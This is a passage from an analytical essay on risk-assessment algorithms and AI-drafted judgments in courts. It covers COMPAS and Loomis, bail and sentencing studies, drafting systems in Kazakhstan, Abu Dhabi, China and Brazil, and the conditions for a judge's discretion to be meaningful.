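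The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, such as how often police had arrested him, and he could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading. That addresses only part of the problem, because Loomis's lawyer could not see how much each answer counted toward the scores. Ryan's lawyer can correct a wrong fact too, but can also see that age and an unproved charge account for five of Ryan's seven points, and argue that they deserve less weight.

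Loomis also objected that the scores described groups rather than him, and that they took account of his sex. The court replied that a score based on group data was acceptable as one piece of information among others. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. The parties could not agree on how the secret formula used sex, but the court accepted that men reoffend more often than women on average and that ignoring this would make the scores less accurate for both.

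The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may a score be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report with COMPAS scores must also list these limits and warn the judge that:

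- Northpointe has kept the weights and calculations secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, no study has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- Northpointe designed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

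These warnings are better than none, but they give a judge no guidance on what to do with the score. A judge who learns that some studies raise questions about race still doesn't know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or as a 4.

The limits are also hard to reconcile with the result. The sentencing judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, which in this case meant prison. The Supreme Court affirmed the sentence because the judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS, and it concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight". The judge may well have been right, but a judge whose sentence is challenged has good reason to say this, and the defendant cannot disprove it.

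Chief Justice Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe although neither side's lawyers could explain how COMPAS worked: "The court needed all the help it could get." In one study she cited, a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests performed as well as COMPAS, which suggests that courts gave up transparency for very little gain in accuracy.

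### How a score can be fair and unfair at once

The warning about race refers to an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica published two months before the ruling. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to have had a high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have had a low score. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

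Both can be true. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of people with a low score do, so a given score indicates the same risk in both groups. But 500 people in group A have a high score, compared with only 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, did not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 400 | 640 |
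| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 33% | 11% |

People in group A who stay out of trouble are three times as likely to have had a high score. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that no score can be fair in both senses when groups reoffend at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. Choosing between the two is therefore another policy decision. The reoffending rates may also mislead because they count arrests, as does the data behind Durham's HART tool.

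### Loomis in later courts

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, and the justices invited the federal government's opinion. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017) summarises that opinion. The government's lawyers thought that risk scores raised new constitutional questions that the Court might need to answer some day, but they considered this a poor case for doing so, partly because the sentence would have been the same anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court (2017) declined to hear the appeal on 26 June, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without approving it.

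Other state courts have mostly avoided the constitutional question. In 2018 the Iowa Supreme Court refused to consider one defendant's due process claim because he had not raised it at sentencing. In 2021 the Michigan Supreme Court turned down a similar appeal in *People of Michigan v. Jose Humberto Canedo*. Justice Cavanagh agreed, but asked how anyone could challenge the accuracy of a prediction about future conduct without knowing how a program had made it.

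In *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024), the Iowa Supreme Court finally ruled in a case where the defendant's lawyer had objected in time. The report on Demetrias Martin, convicted of robbery, included a short paragraph that rated him a high risk for violent reoffending, without listing any factors or explaining the rating. His lawyer objected that he could not respond to a bare conclusion. The sentencing judge said she would give the rating minimal weight because she didn't know what had gone into it either. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, holding that a judge may consider such a rating if the defendant knew about it and has not presented evidence of "some actual unsoundness" in the tool.

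The court pointed out that Martin's lawyer had had the report for two months and could have called its author to testify. But a report's author may know only which boxes to fill in, and a defendant with a public defender can rarely hire a statistician. The ruling puts the burden of exposing a flaw on the defendant, who has the least information about the tool. The court did not say what the state must show to prove that a tool is "validated", as Iowa's robbery law requires.

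Defendants have kept losing such challenges since then. In February 2025 the Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) rejected another as too late. A month later, in *State of Iowa v. Ryan Matthew Allen* (2025), the court upheld a sentence even though the risk assessment had counted the defendant's unemployment before prison and he now had a prison job.

A defendant may lose an appeal even after proving that his risk score was wrong. In *State v. Thor L. Jepsen*, heard by the Wisconsin Court of Appeals, the defendant showed that his score had been added up incorrectly on the Static-99R, a tool for assessing sexual offenders. The report called him a "low-moderate" risk instead of "low". The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same, and the appeal failed. As in *Loomis*, the judge's own account of how little the score had mattered was decisive.

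### The outcomes nobody sees

The argument for using risk scores is that judges predict badly. This is hard to test because court records show whether a released defendant missed a hearing, but not whether a detained defendant would have come back. The PSA's developers faced this problem when they left out people who had stayed in jail.

Suppose judges release 800 of 1,000 defendants, and a program would have released 100 of the 200 they detained. If a researcher assumes that those 100 would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores, the program may look better than it is, because a judge may have detained one of them for threatening a witness in the courtroom, which no database records.

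Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three colleagues found a partial solution in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which used 758,027 bail cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If a lenient judge released 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one released 80, the researchers could take the 90, whose behaviour they knew, and have their program pick ten more to detain. They could then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80.

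The program chose better than the strict judges did. In one simulation, it reduced "crime" by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failure to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The judges made their worst mistakes with the riskiest 1% of defendants. They released almost half of them, and 56% of those released missed a hearing.

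This is the best evidence that algorithms could improve bail decisions, and it covers far more people than any trial. But the largest gains come from a simulation that had to make assumptions about defendants whom even lenient judges detain. It also assumed that courts would do what the program recommended.

### What judges do with the scores

A risk score can predict accurately without affecting judges' decisions, and many evaluations test only its accuracy. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), for example, tested how well the PSA predicted missed hearings and new arrests in that South Dakota county, including by race and gender.

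Kentucky provides unusually good evidence, because its judges had the scores before they had recommendations. In June 2011 a new law made risk assessment a required part of bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. A judge who wanted money had to give a reason, though a few words would do. (The rule that lets court officers release some defendants without a judge is separate.)

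*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. According to *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023), judges began to receive recommendations only for defendants below a sharp cut-off. Defendants just below and just above it were almost equally risky, and judges had also seen their scores before the reform, so if judges suddenly treated the two groups differently, the recommendation was the likely cause. Albright found that lenient recommendations led to 30–40% more lenient bail decisions in cases near the cut-off.

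Megan Stevenson studied the wider effects of the same law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million Kentucky cases. Judges changed their bail orders significantly, but the share of defendants who left jail rose only slightly. This may be partly because a defendant who would have paid a $500 bail leaves jail whether or not the judge waives it. Missed hearings and new offences also increased a little. Over time, judges drifted back towards their old habits.

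In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia. The state's legislature had asked for a tool that would divert the least risky quarter of drug and property offenders from prison, so the cut-off originally reflected how many people the state wanted to keep out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the state adopted the tool in the early 2000s, and compared offenders on either side of the cut-off. The tool led judges to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

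One reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores. Judges often treated them leniently anyway, because many people consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. Stevenson and Doleac point out that researchers who look only at reoffending would count this leniency as a prediction error, even though the judges may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that youth mattered more.

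Researchers ran the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff calculated scores for every case but gave them to the judge in only about half, chosen at random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed early data on 1,891 first arrests. Giving the judge the PSA had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

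In 2025 some of the same researchers used the trial to test whether the PSA had made the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Nobody knows how many defendants would have behaved well without cash bail, but as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues point out in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, random assignment makes the share about the same in both halves of the trial. So if one half has ten fewer people who were released without cash bail and behaved well, about ten more people in that half must have had to pay needlessly. The researchers found that the PSA didn't make the decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the tool's recommendations, or with those of a large language model, would have made them worse.

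In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined judges in one US city who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations, using data that begin in October 2016. They estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so that they could evaluate overrides that detained people as well as those that released them. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it, and most of these did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to reject. The remaining judges beat the algorithm, as NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* also reports. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic but uninformative facts.

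### Why the findings differ

Judges respond more when a recommendation changes what they have to do. Kentucky's law made leniency the default and required judges to give a reason for departing from it, whereas the judge in Dane County could simply ignore the advice. A score with no default, like the COMPAS bar charts in Loomis's report, leaves even more to the judge. The same formula can therefore change many decisions in one court and almost none in another.

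Blame probably influences judges as much as information does. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, a newspaper may print her name. If she detains someone harmless, nobody finds out, because no one, including researchers, can observe what he would have done if released. Albright interprets the Kentucky results as showing that a lenient recommendation reduces the blame for a mistake, because the judge can say she followed the algorithm. *Who decides?* (Camner McKay, 2025) stresses that decisions changed even though the predictions had not.

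Election pressure can also make judges follow recommendations more often. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. The change temporarily kept more people in jail but did little for public safety, since misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

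Information that the score leaves out can help or hurt a judge's decision. Daniel's hospital letter and a credible threat to a witness are good reasons to depart from a recommendation, but a defendant's bad manners in court probably are not. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges had access to such extra information and still did no better than chance with it, which suggests that it is hard to tell the useful facts from the vivid ones.

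Bail and sentencing also have different aims. Under New York's law, judges deciding bail had to consider a single risk, so researchers could fairly compare them with a program that predicted it. Sentencing is meant to punish as well, and a judge in Virginia who was lenient with a teenager was not trying to minimise reoffending. The gains that Kleinberg and his colleagues simulated are therefore more believable for bail than they would be for sentencing.

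Much of the difference between the results in Dane County and the unnamed city may come from how strict the recommendations were. A tool that recommends cash bail too readily will compare badly with a lenient judge even if it ranks defendants perfectly by risk. Changing the score at which it recommends cash bail could reverse the result without changing any defendant's score. Dane County's 1,891 cases also all come from one county with few decision-makers, who may have been better than most.

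In both Kentucky and Virginia, the scores had less influence as time passed, so an evaluation of the first year would have found a stronger effect than one of the fifth. Judges may have lost interest once the training sessions ended, or lost confidence after a recommended release went wrong.

### Unequal departures

A tool that treats everyone alike can still lead to unequal results if judges follow its recommendations for some people and not for others. Albright tested this in an earlier paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). Judges were more likely to reject the default of release without money bail for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants with the same scores. Judges in whiter counties also followed the new default more often, which helped white defendants more even where each judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

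Stevenson found that racial gaps in detention across Kentucky seemed to change after 2011, but once she accounted for different regional trends, risk assessment had no effect on them. This doesn't contradict Albright's study, which looked at judges' initial bail decisions, while Stevenson looked at who stayed in jail. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found some evidence that racial disparities grew in the courts that used the scores most. The Dane County trial found little effect on racial differences, though with fewer than 2,000 cases it could have missed a modest one.

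Wealth has received less attention. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges an invented drug case, varying whether the defendant was poor or fairly well off and whether the file included a risk assessment. The same risk information made judges less likely to imprison the well-off defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. One explanation is that judges find a moderate risk reassuring in someone with a good job but see it as confirming their concerns about someone without one. Real files contain far more detail than the invented case. But a judge who gets a PSA score, which leaves out employment and housing, will usually learn about both from the lawyers within minutes.

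## Judgments drafted by AI and signed by judges

A judge who receives a risk score still has to decide what to do with it and explain her decision. A drafting tool leaves her much less to do, because it reads the case file and writes a proposed ruling, with findings of fact, reasons and an outcome, which becomes a binding judgment when she signs it.

The main difference between a draft and a forecast is how much work the judge must do if she disregards it. Ignoring a forecast that an appeal will fail adds no work, because she was going to write the judgment anyway, but if she rejects a draft, she has to write her own ruling, as Daniel's judge had to when the software had already filled in a detention order. A draft has the advantage of giving reasons she can check. But it usually doesn't include a percentage showing how likely the outcome is, so the draft for a finely balanced case can be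 worded as confidently as the draft for an easy one.

### From the file to the signature

Suppose Ms Weber returns her objection form in time, and her dispute with the bicycle shop goes to an imaginary court that uses a drafting tool. The software processes the invoice, both sides' arguments and 40 pages of emails, then drafts a judgment ordering her to pay the €900 because she has not proved that the frame was already faulty when she bought it.

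The draft leaves out a rule of German consumer law, under which a defect that appears within a year of delivery is generally presumed to have been there from the start. It also leaves out an email in which the shop's mechanic mentions seeing the same crack in other frames. The judge knows the rule, so she may notice the first mistake just by reading the draft, but she can't notice the second without opening the emails.

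| Step | What the software supplies | How the judge can change the result | What she may miss if she reads only the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the file | A short account of each side's case | Read the documents | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Identifying the issues | A list of disputed points | Add or reword a point | An argument missing from the list |
| Finding facts | Proposed findings | Question the parties and witnesses | Evidence against the findings |
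| Applying the law | Rules, precedents and reasoning | Look up the sources and search for others | Invented or misdescribed precedents |
| Choosing the outcome | A proposed order | Write a different order and new reasons | How good a draft for the other side would have been |
| Signing | A finished text | Refuse to sign | All of the above |

The judge can change the result at every stage, but later changes take more work. If she finds the mechanic's email while reading the file, she only has to make a note of it, but once she has read a complete draft, she has to take apart an argument that seemed to hold together without it.

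A judge can reduce this problem by reading the file, hearing the parties and reaching a decision before she asks for a draft, as the Cartagena judge said he had done before consulting ChatGPT. Or the software could write two drafts, one for each side, so that both outcomes are equally easy to sign. That would double the reading, which may be why courts prefer a single draft.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's courts use AI drafts on a large scale. In December 2026, while discussing whether AI could replace arbitrators, the legislator Yevgeny Bolgert said that AI already drafts standard rulings in the most common types of court cases, and that the judge then proofreads the text, makes the decision and signs it (Басенова, 2026, *ИИ вместо судей*, "AI instead of judges").

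Much of this software is simpler than the word "AI" suggests. Aslambek Mergaliyev, the chairman of the Supreme Court, explains in *Digital transformation of the judicial system* that a "robot" prepares drafts where the law leaves judges little discretion. His example is an order that bars a debtor from leaving the country. The software checks whether the debtor received proper notice and whether the debt exceeds 40 "monthly calculation indices", a unit the state uses for fines and benefits. Within a minute, it produces a draft that grants the ban if both conditions are met and refuses it otherwise.

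Mergaliyev writes that in these cases the judge does not evaluate evidence or examine legal norms. He considers the arrangement constitutional because the judge remains responsible for signing. It resembles the German payment order system, except that a judge signs at the end. How much the judge adds depends on whether she ever checks that the database records are accurate. For example, if an official sent the notice to an old address, the record might still show that the debtor had been notified.

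The same kind of software drafts orders for child support. Since August 2024 it has also handled administrative offences in which nobody contests the evidence, such as minor traffic accidents where the people involved need a ruling only to claim on their insurance. The system converts the official record of the offence into a draft ruling, and people can receive the signed version on the day the case reaches the court. This is convenient when everyone really agrees. But the draft starts from an official's version of events, so a driver who didn't realise he could dispute it depends on the judge to spot a problem.

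Official figures show how common automation is, but not how carefully judges review the output. Orda.kz's *Supreme Court Chair Meets with President Toqayev* reports that Mergaliyev told Kazakhstan's president the courts had processed 665,000 of two million cases and "materials" through automation in 2024. He also said that 98.9% of local courts' decisions had been upheld as lawful and justified, and gave AI part of the credit. That percentage is weak evidence about the drafts, since people seldom appeal rulings in cases they never contested.

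The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Kazakhstan* (2026), an independent survey of the country's legal AI as of July 2026, describes the drafts as a tool for routine, uncontested matters that can handle as much as a quarter of a judge's workload. It finds no public record of similar adoption in criminal proceedings, though it lists a tool that reportedly suggests the "optimal" punishment. Judges receive no mandatory training in AI. The survey does not test the quality of the drafts, and neither the institute nor Mergaliyev reports how often judges decide differently from what the draft proposes, which would be the most useful figure.

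Kazakhstan is also preparing for harder cases. Silk Way TV's *Judge's digital assistant rollout nears completion in Kazakhstan* describes a separate assistant that helps structure claims and predicts outcomes from similar decisions. Mergaliyev writes that a prototype "similar to ChatGPT" for drafting court decisions is nearly complete. A judge could no longer check a draft from such a tool by confirming two facts.

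Saken Abdolla, a judge of the Supreme Court, argues in Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *ИИ в судебной системе* (2026) that it must be clear how a court uses an AI tool, who checks the result, and whether the tool affects the parties' rights in a hidden or unexplained way. If the parties know that a draft exists and can see its summary of their arguments, they can point out what is missing, as Ms Weber would have done with the email.

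### Abu Dhabi

In July 2026, Abu Dhabi's judicial department announced an AI platform covering every stage of a case, starting with criminal cases, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026). The first phase was planned for September, with the rest to follow over 18 months. The department promised "full human supervision and validation".

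The first phase of Abu Dhabi's judicial AI platform was in operation by 28 September, according to Aletihad's *قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026). It includes a "Judicial Assistant" for prosecutors and criminal courts, which analyses certain types of case, recommends decisions, and drafts judgments that cite legislation and earlier rulings. The recommendations do not bind the judge or prosecutor, who makes the final decision.

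This tool is much more ambitious than Kazakhstan's travel-ban software because it recommends outcomes in cases where a judge may have to weigh evidence and choose a sentence. It also serves both prosecutors and judges. Suppose it overlooks a receipt that supports a suspect's alibi. The prosecutor may charge him because of the omission, and the judge may then receive a draft conviction that also leaves out the receipt. If both officials relied on the same analysis, their reviews of the case would not be independent.

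The law firm HSF Kramer expects the platform to shorten litigation, but the department does not appear to have published how many judgments the assistant has drafted or how often judges have rejected its recommendations. Independent evidence is also lacking. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) dates from March, before the platform existed.

### China and Brazil

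Chinese courts have had drafting software for longer. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes a system introduced in 2015 to make rulings in similar cases consistent. It varies by province but includes programs that find comparable cases, analyse how courts decided them, and generate a judgment. Part of its purpose was to strengthen supervision of ordinary judges and restrict their discretion.

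In Hangzhou, an assistant called Xiao Zhi has been in use since 2019. It summarises disputes, evaluates evidence and drafts documents, and it helped take one widely publicised case from start to finish in under 30 minutes. Ferrari and colleagues write that a "Robojudge" there can also decide e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes. They add that in some contexts human judges who disagree with the AI must explain why in writing, which suggests that a judge still issues the ruling. China's Supreme People's Court has also barred AI from deciding in a judge's place since 2022.

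Shenzhen's intermediate court introduced a system based on a language model in 2024. *How Do Judges Use Large Language Models? Evidence from Shenzhen* (2024), by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, describes a process in which the judge enters a provisional decision and the model then writes reasons for it. The judge still chooses the outcome, but no longer tests it by trying to write an opinion that justifies it. Because the model can produce plausible reasons for almost any result, a judge with a mistaken first impression may get a persuasive defence of it.

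Judges can also face pressure from their superiors to agree with the software. FaXin, a national legal AI model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, issues an alert for supervisory review when a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, according to Ferrari and colleagues. It also keeps a time-stamped record of every action, which feeds into the judge's performance review. Ferrari and colleagues take this account from an unpublished manuscript by two other scholars. If it is accurate, a recommendation that is officially only a "reference" works more like a default, because a judge who follows it avoids an alert. Litigants see the judgment but not the data or algorithms that influenced it. Later versions of the model may also be trained on judgments that earlier versions shaped.

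Brazil's rules let judges use AI to draft decisions but try to stop it from choosing the outcome. ASSIS, an assistant at Rio de Janeiro's state court, drafts decisions from the case file and existing case law at a judge's request. Logos, at the Superior Court of Justice, helps prepare draft rulings in repetitive cases. Under Resolution 615, a person must review AI-generated text before it goes into a decision, and judges may not ask the software what they should decide. Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge who helped write the resolution, and her co-authors describe this as keeping the reasoning human in substance as well as form. But every complete draft includes an outcome, so a judge who requests one without saying who should win has in effect asked the software what to decide. Nobody could tell from the finished judgment that this had happened.

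### When review failed

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained mistakes typical of chatbots. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers pointed out that his opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that do not appear in the law.

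Neither judge publicly explained the mistakes until October 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley released their letters. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges wrote that the documents had gone out before the usual checks. Neals withdrew his opinion and put his ban on AI in writing. Wingate issued a corrected order and required a second person to review drafts, with printed copies of the cited cases.

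In both cases the remedy was quick and easy because the judges acknowledged the errors and corrected their own rulings. The corrections also depended on opposing lawyers who read the decisions closely. A person without a lawyer might not have known that a quotation was false.

According to press reports, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of robbery in June 2025 and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The written judgment still contained a chatbot's note offering a rewritten section ready to copy and paste. In October an appeal court annulled the conviction, ordered a new trial before a different judge, and referred the first judge's conduct to the province's highest court.

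A defendant in a criminal case is entitled to a judge's own assessment of the evidence, and the leftover note made it impossible to know how much of the assessment was the judge's. The appeal court could have checked the reasons and upheld the conviction if they were sound, but annulment protects that right better than a corrected text would. However, it requires witnesses to testify again and the victim to wait for another verdict.

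All three mistakes came to light because the software left traces that a careful reader could recognise. As language models improve, they will probably invent fewer cases, and judges will learn to delete the chatbot's notes. A judge who signs a well-written draft without opening the case file leaves no such trace. The known incidents therefore can't show how often review fails, and fewer incidents would not prove that judges were reading more carefully.

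### Suing the judge

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant in Nevada sued a state judge in federal court, alleging that she had "relied wholly on artificial intelligence" to rule in his case. Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the lawsuit in August 2026. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who argued for machine judges, published extracts from the ruling on Reason.

American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously or made a mistake. The exceptions are acts that were not judicial in nature and acts for which the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. The litigant argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling without human thought was not a judicial act and a judge who had delegated all of her decision-making had acted outside her jurisdiction.

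Courts decide whether an act is judicial by looking at whether it is a normal function of a judge, whether it happened in her chambers, whether the dispute concerns a case before her, and whether the act arose from dealing with her in her official role. Navarro found that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function and that the dispute was about a case before this judge. Nobody alleged that anything happened outside chambers. The litigant cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction.

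The test concerns what the judge did, not how she reached her decision, so the alleged use of AI made no difference. Navarro assumed the allegation was true, as courts do at this stage, and held that the lawsuit would fail anyway. She did not find that the state judge had used AI, nor did she endorse letting software decide cases.

There are good reasons for the result. If such an allegation could defeat immunity, almost any losing party could make it, and judges would have to defend themselves by revealing how they had prepared their rulings. But the litigant's argument was not frivolous, because it resembles the argument from responsibility, which holds that a ruling needs a human author. Immunity law, as Navarro applied it, only requires the person who issued the ruling to be a judge doing a judge's job.

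Volokh notes that the litigant can still raise his objection in a state appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. But an appeal court mainly examines whether the ruling was right, so it may uphold a correct one even if the judge never read the file. A disciplinary body can punish the judge for not reading the file, but usually can't change the ruling. Both would also need evidence of what happened in chambers, such as drafts or software logs, which a litigant rarely has.

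### Whether a draft sways its reader

Most relevant experiments on judges have tested the effect of a single number rather than a complete draft. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked 167 American federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured man. Some of them first had to rule on a plainly hopeless argument that his claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. The $75,000 figure was unrelated to his injuries, but it still seems to have lowered their awards.

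In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German lawyers roll dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either 3 or 9. Lawyers who rolled a 3 chose an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled a 9 chose nearly eight, although both groups had seen that the number came from dice.

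Psychologists call this anchoring. A draft that proposes a prison term or an amount of damages supplies an anchor, and unlike the dice, it appears relevant. The draft also contains arguments, whose effect is harder to predict. Good arguments might strengthen the anchor, but bad ones might lead the judge to ignore it. In the Stanford comparison, law professors usually preferred a language model's answers to their colleagues', which suggests that legally trained readers will often find such arguments good. However, those professors were choosing between two answers, and a judge with one draft has nothing to compare it with.

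The cases were invented, and the participants had little time. An experiment on drafting tools would need to give some judges only the case file and others the same file with a draft, and some of the drafts should contain a planted mistake. Researchers could then count how many judges signed a draft without correcting the mistake. They could also tell half of the judges to write down a provisional decision before seeing the draft, to test whether changing the order of work helps.

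### The comparison with clerks

Defenders of drafting tools reply that judges have always signed text written by other people. In many American courts, law clerks, often recent graduates, write the first drafts of opinions. William Rehnquist, a former chief justice of the United States, openly described how his clerks did this. If a recent graduate may write the draft, defenders argue, it is not obvious why software that can draw on more law may not.

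A judge does not have to write every word of a judgment herself, because she can answer for any text she has checked and adopted, whoever wrote it. A judge who signs a clerk's draft unread fails the litigant as badly as one who signs a chatbot's draft unread, so objecting only to the chatbot's is a double standard.

But Rehnquist's clerks began to write only after the justices had voted and he had explained the result he wanted, so they were not free to choose the outcome. A tool that recommends a decision before the judge has formed a view has a different role. Some trial judges do ask clerks for a recommendation first, which is closer to what such a tool does.

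A judge can also question a clerk. If she asks why the draft ignores the mechanic's email, the clerk may admit to not having read that far. A language model can also generate an explanation, but it is no more reliable than the reasons in the model's draft. Over a year, a judge learns that one clerk is careless with dates and another is too generous to claimants, and she checks their work accordingly. She may learn the software's usual errors too, but an update could suddenly change them.

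Speed may matter most in ordinary courts. If a clerk takes two days to write a draft, the judge can read the file in the meantime. But if software supplies 50 drafts each morning and the court expects her to clear them by evening, she has less than ten minutes for each in an eight-hour day. That is enough time to confirm the two facts needed for a travel ban in Kazakhstan, but not to read 40 pages of emails. Courts could use the time saved on writing to let judges read more, but a court that buys the software to reduce a backlog will be tempted to assign them more cases.

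The options of using clerks and using software also overlap, since the clerk who prepared the Mississippi order used AI. The judge was reviewing the clerk's work and may not have known that AI had contributed to it.

Courts have already had to decide whether a judgment is valid when someone else wrote most of it. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a trial judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the winning side's written arguments. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone did not invalidate the judgment. The hospital, which had lost at trial, had to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not put their mind to the issues. It couldn't, partly because the judge had rejected some of the winning side's arguments. The hospital's lawyers could show the copying by comparing the judgment with their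 opponent's brief. A litigant who suspects that a judge signed an AI draft without reading it would need the draft to make a similar comparison, and courts normally keep drafts confidential.

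## When a judge's discretion is meaningful

A judge has meaningful discretion if she could depart from the software's recommendation and would do so when it is wrong. The ruling alone doesn't show whether she has it, because a judge who agreed with a score after an hour's thought and one who never opened the file may sign identical orders. But an outsider can check five conditions on which meaningful discretion depends.

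| Condition | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Power to depart | Whether the rules let the judge reject the tool's output, and in which direction |
| Information beyond the output | Whether the file contains relevant facts that the tool ignored, and whether the judge opened it |
| Time and skill | How many cases she has each day, and whether she finds mistakes that a tester has planted in practice files |
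| No penalty for departing | Whether a departure brings extra paperwork, an alert to a superior or a worse appraisal |
| Departures that track errors | Whether her departures correct more mistakes than they create |

### Hard cases for each condition

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer asks the woman a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether he used a weapon, and the program adds up the weighted answers to produce a risk level, which helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022).

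This power to depart works in only one direction. That makes sense if leaving a woman unprotected is much worse than guarding one who was never in danger, although patrols are limited and the designers set the thresholds partly to match the resources available. In other settings, a one-way power could be useless to the person who needs it. If Daniel's judge could raise his score but not lower it, her discretion could not get him out of jail.

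It is harder to tell whether a judge has enough information, because a thick file may contain only one opinion. In Catalonia, prison staff enter facts about each prisoner into a system called RisCanvi, which rates the risk of reoffending and of several kinds of violence. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) describes how prison boards use these ratings when they propose leave or parole, and how the boards' reports then go to the supervising judge. If the psychologist, the social worker and the board all saw the rating before they wrote anything, the judge can learn very little from their agreement, because the rating may have influenced all of them.

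A judge also needs to know what went into a rating. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that Spanish prisons use a ten-factor risk table from the 1990s, which more than 200 court rulings cited in 2024. The table classifies foreign prisoners without ties as high risk even if they have no other risk factors. A judge who sees only "high risk" can't tell whether the rating is based on a violent past or on being a foreigner without ties.

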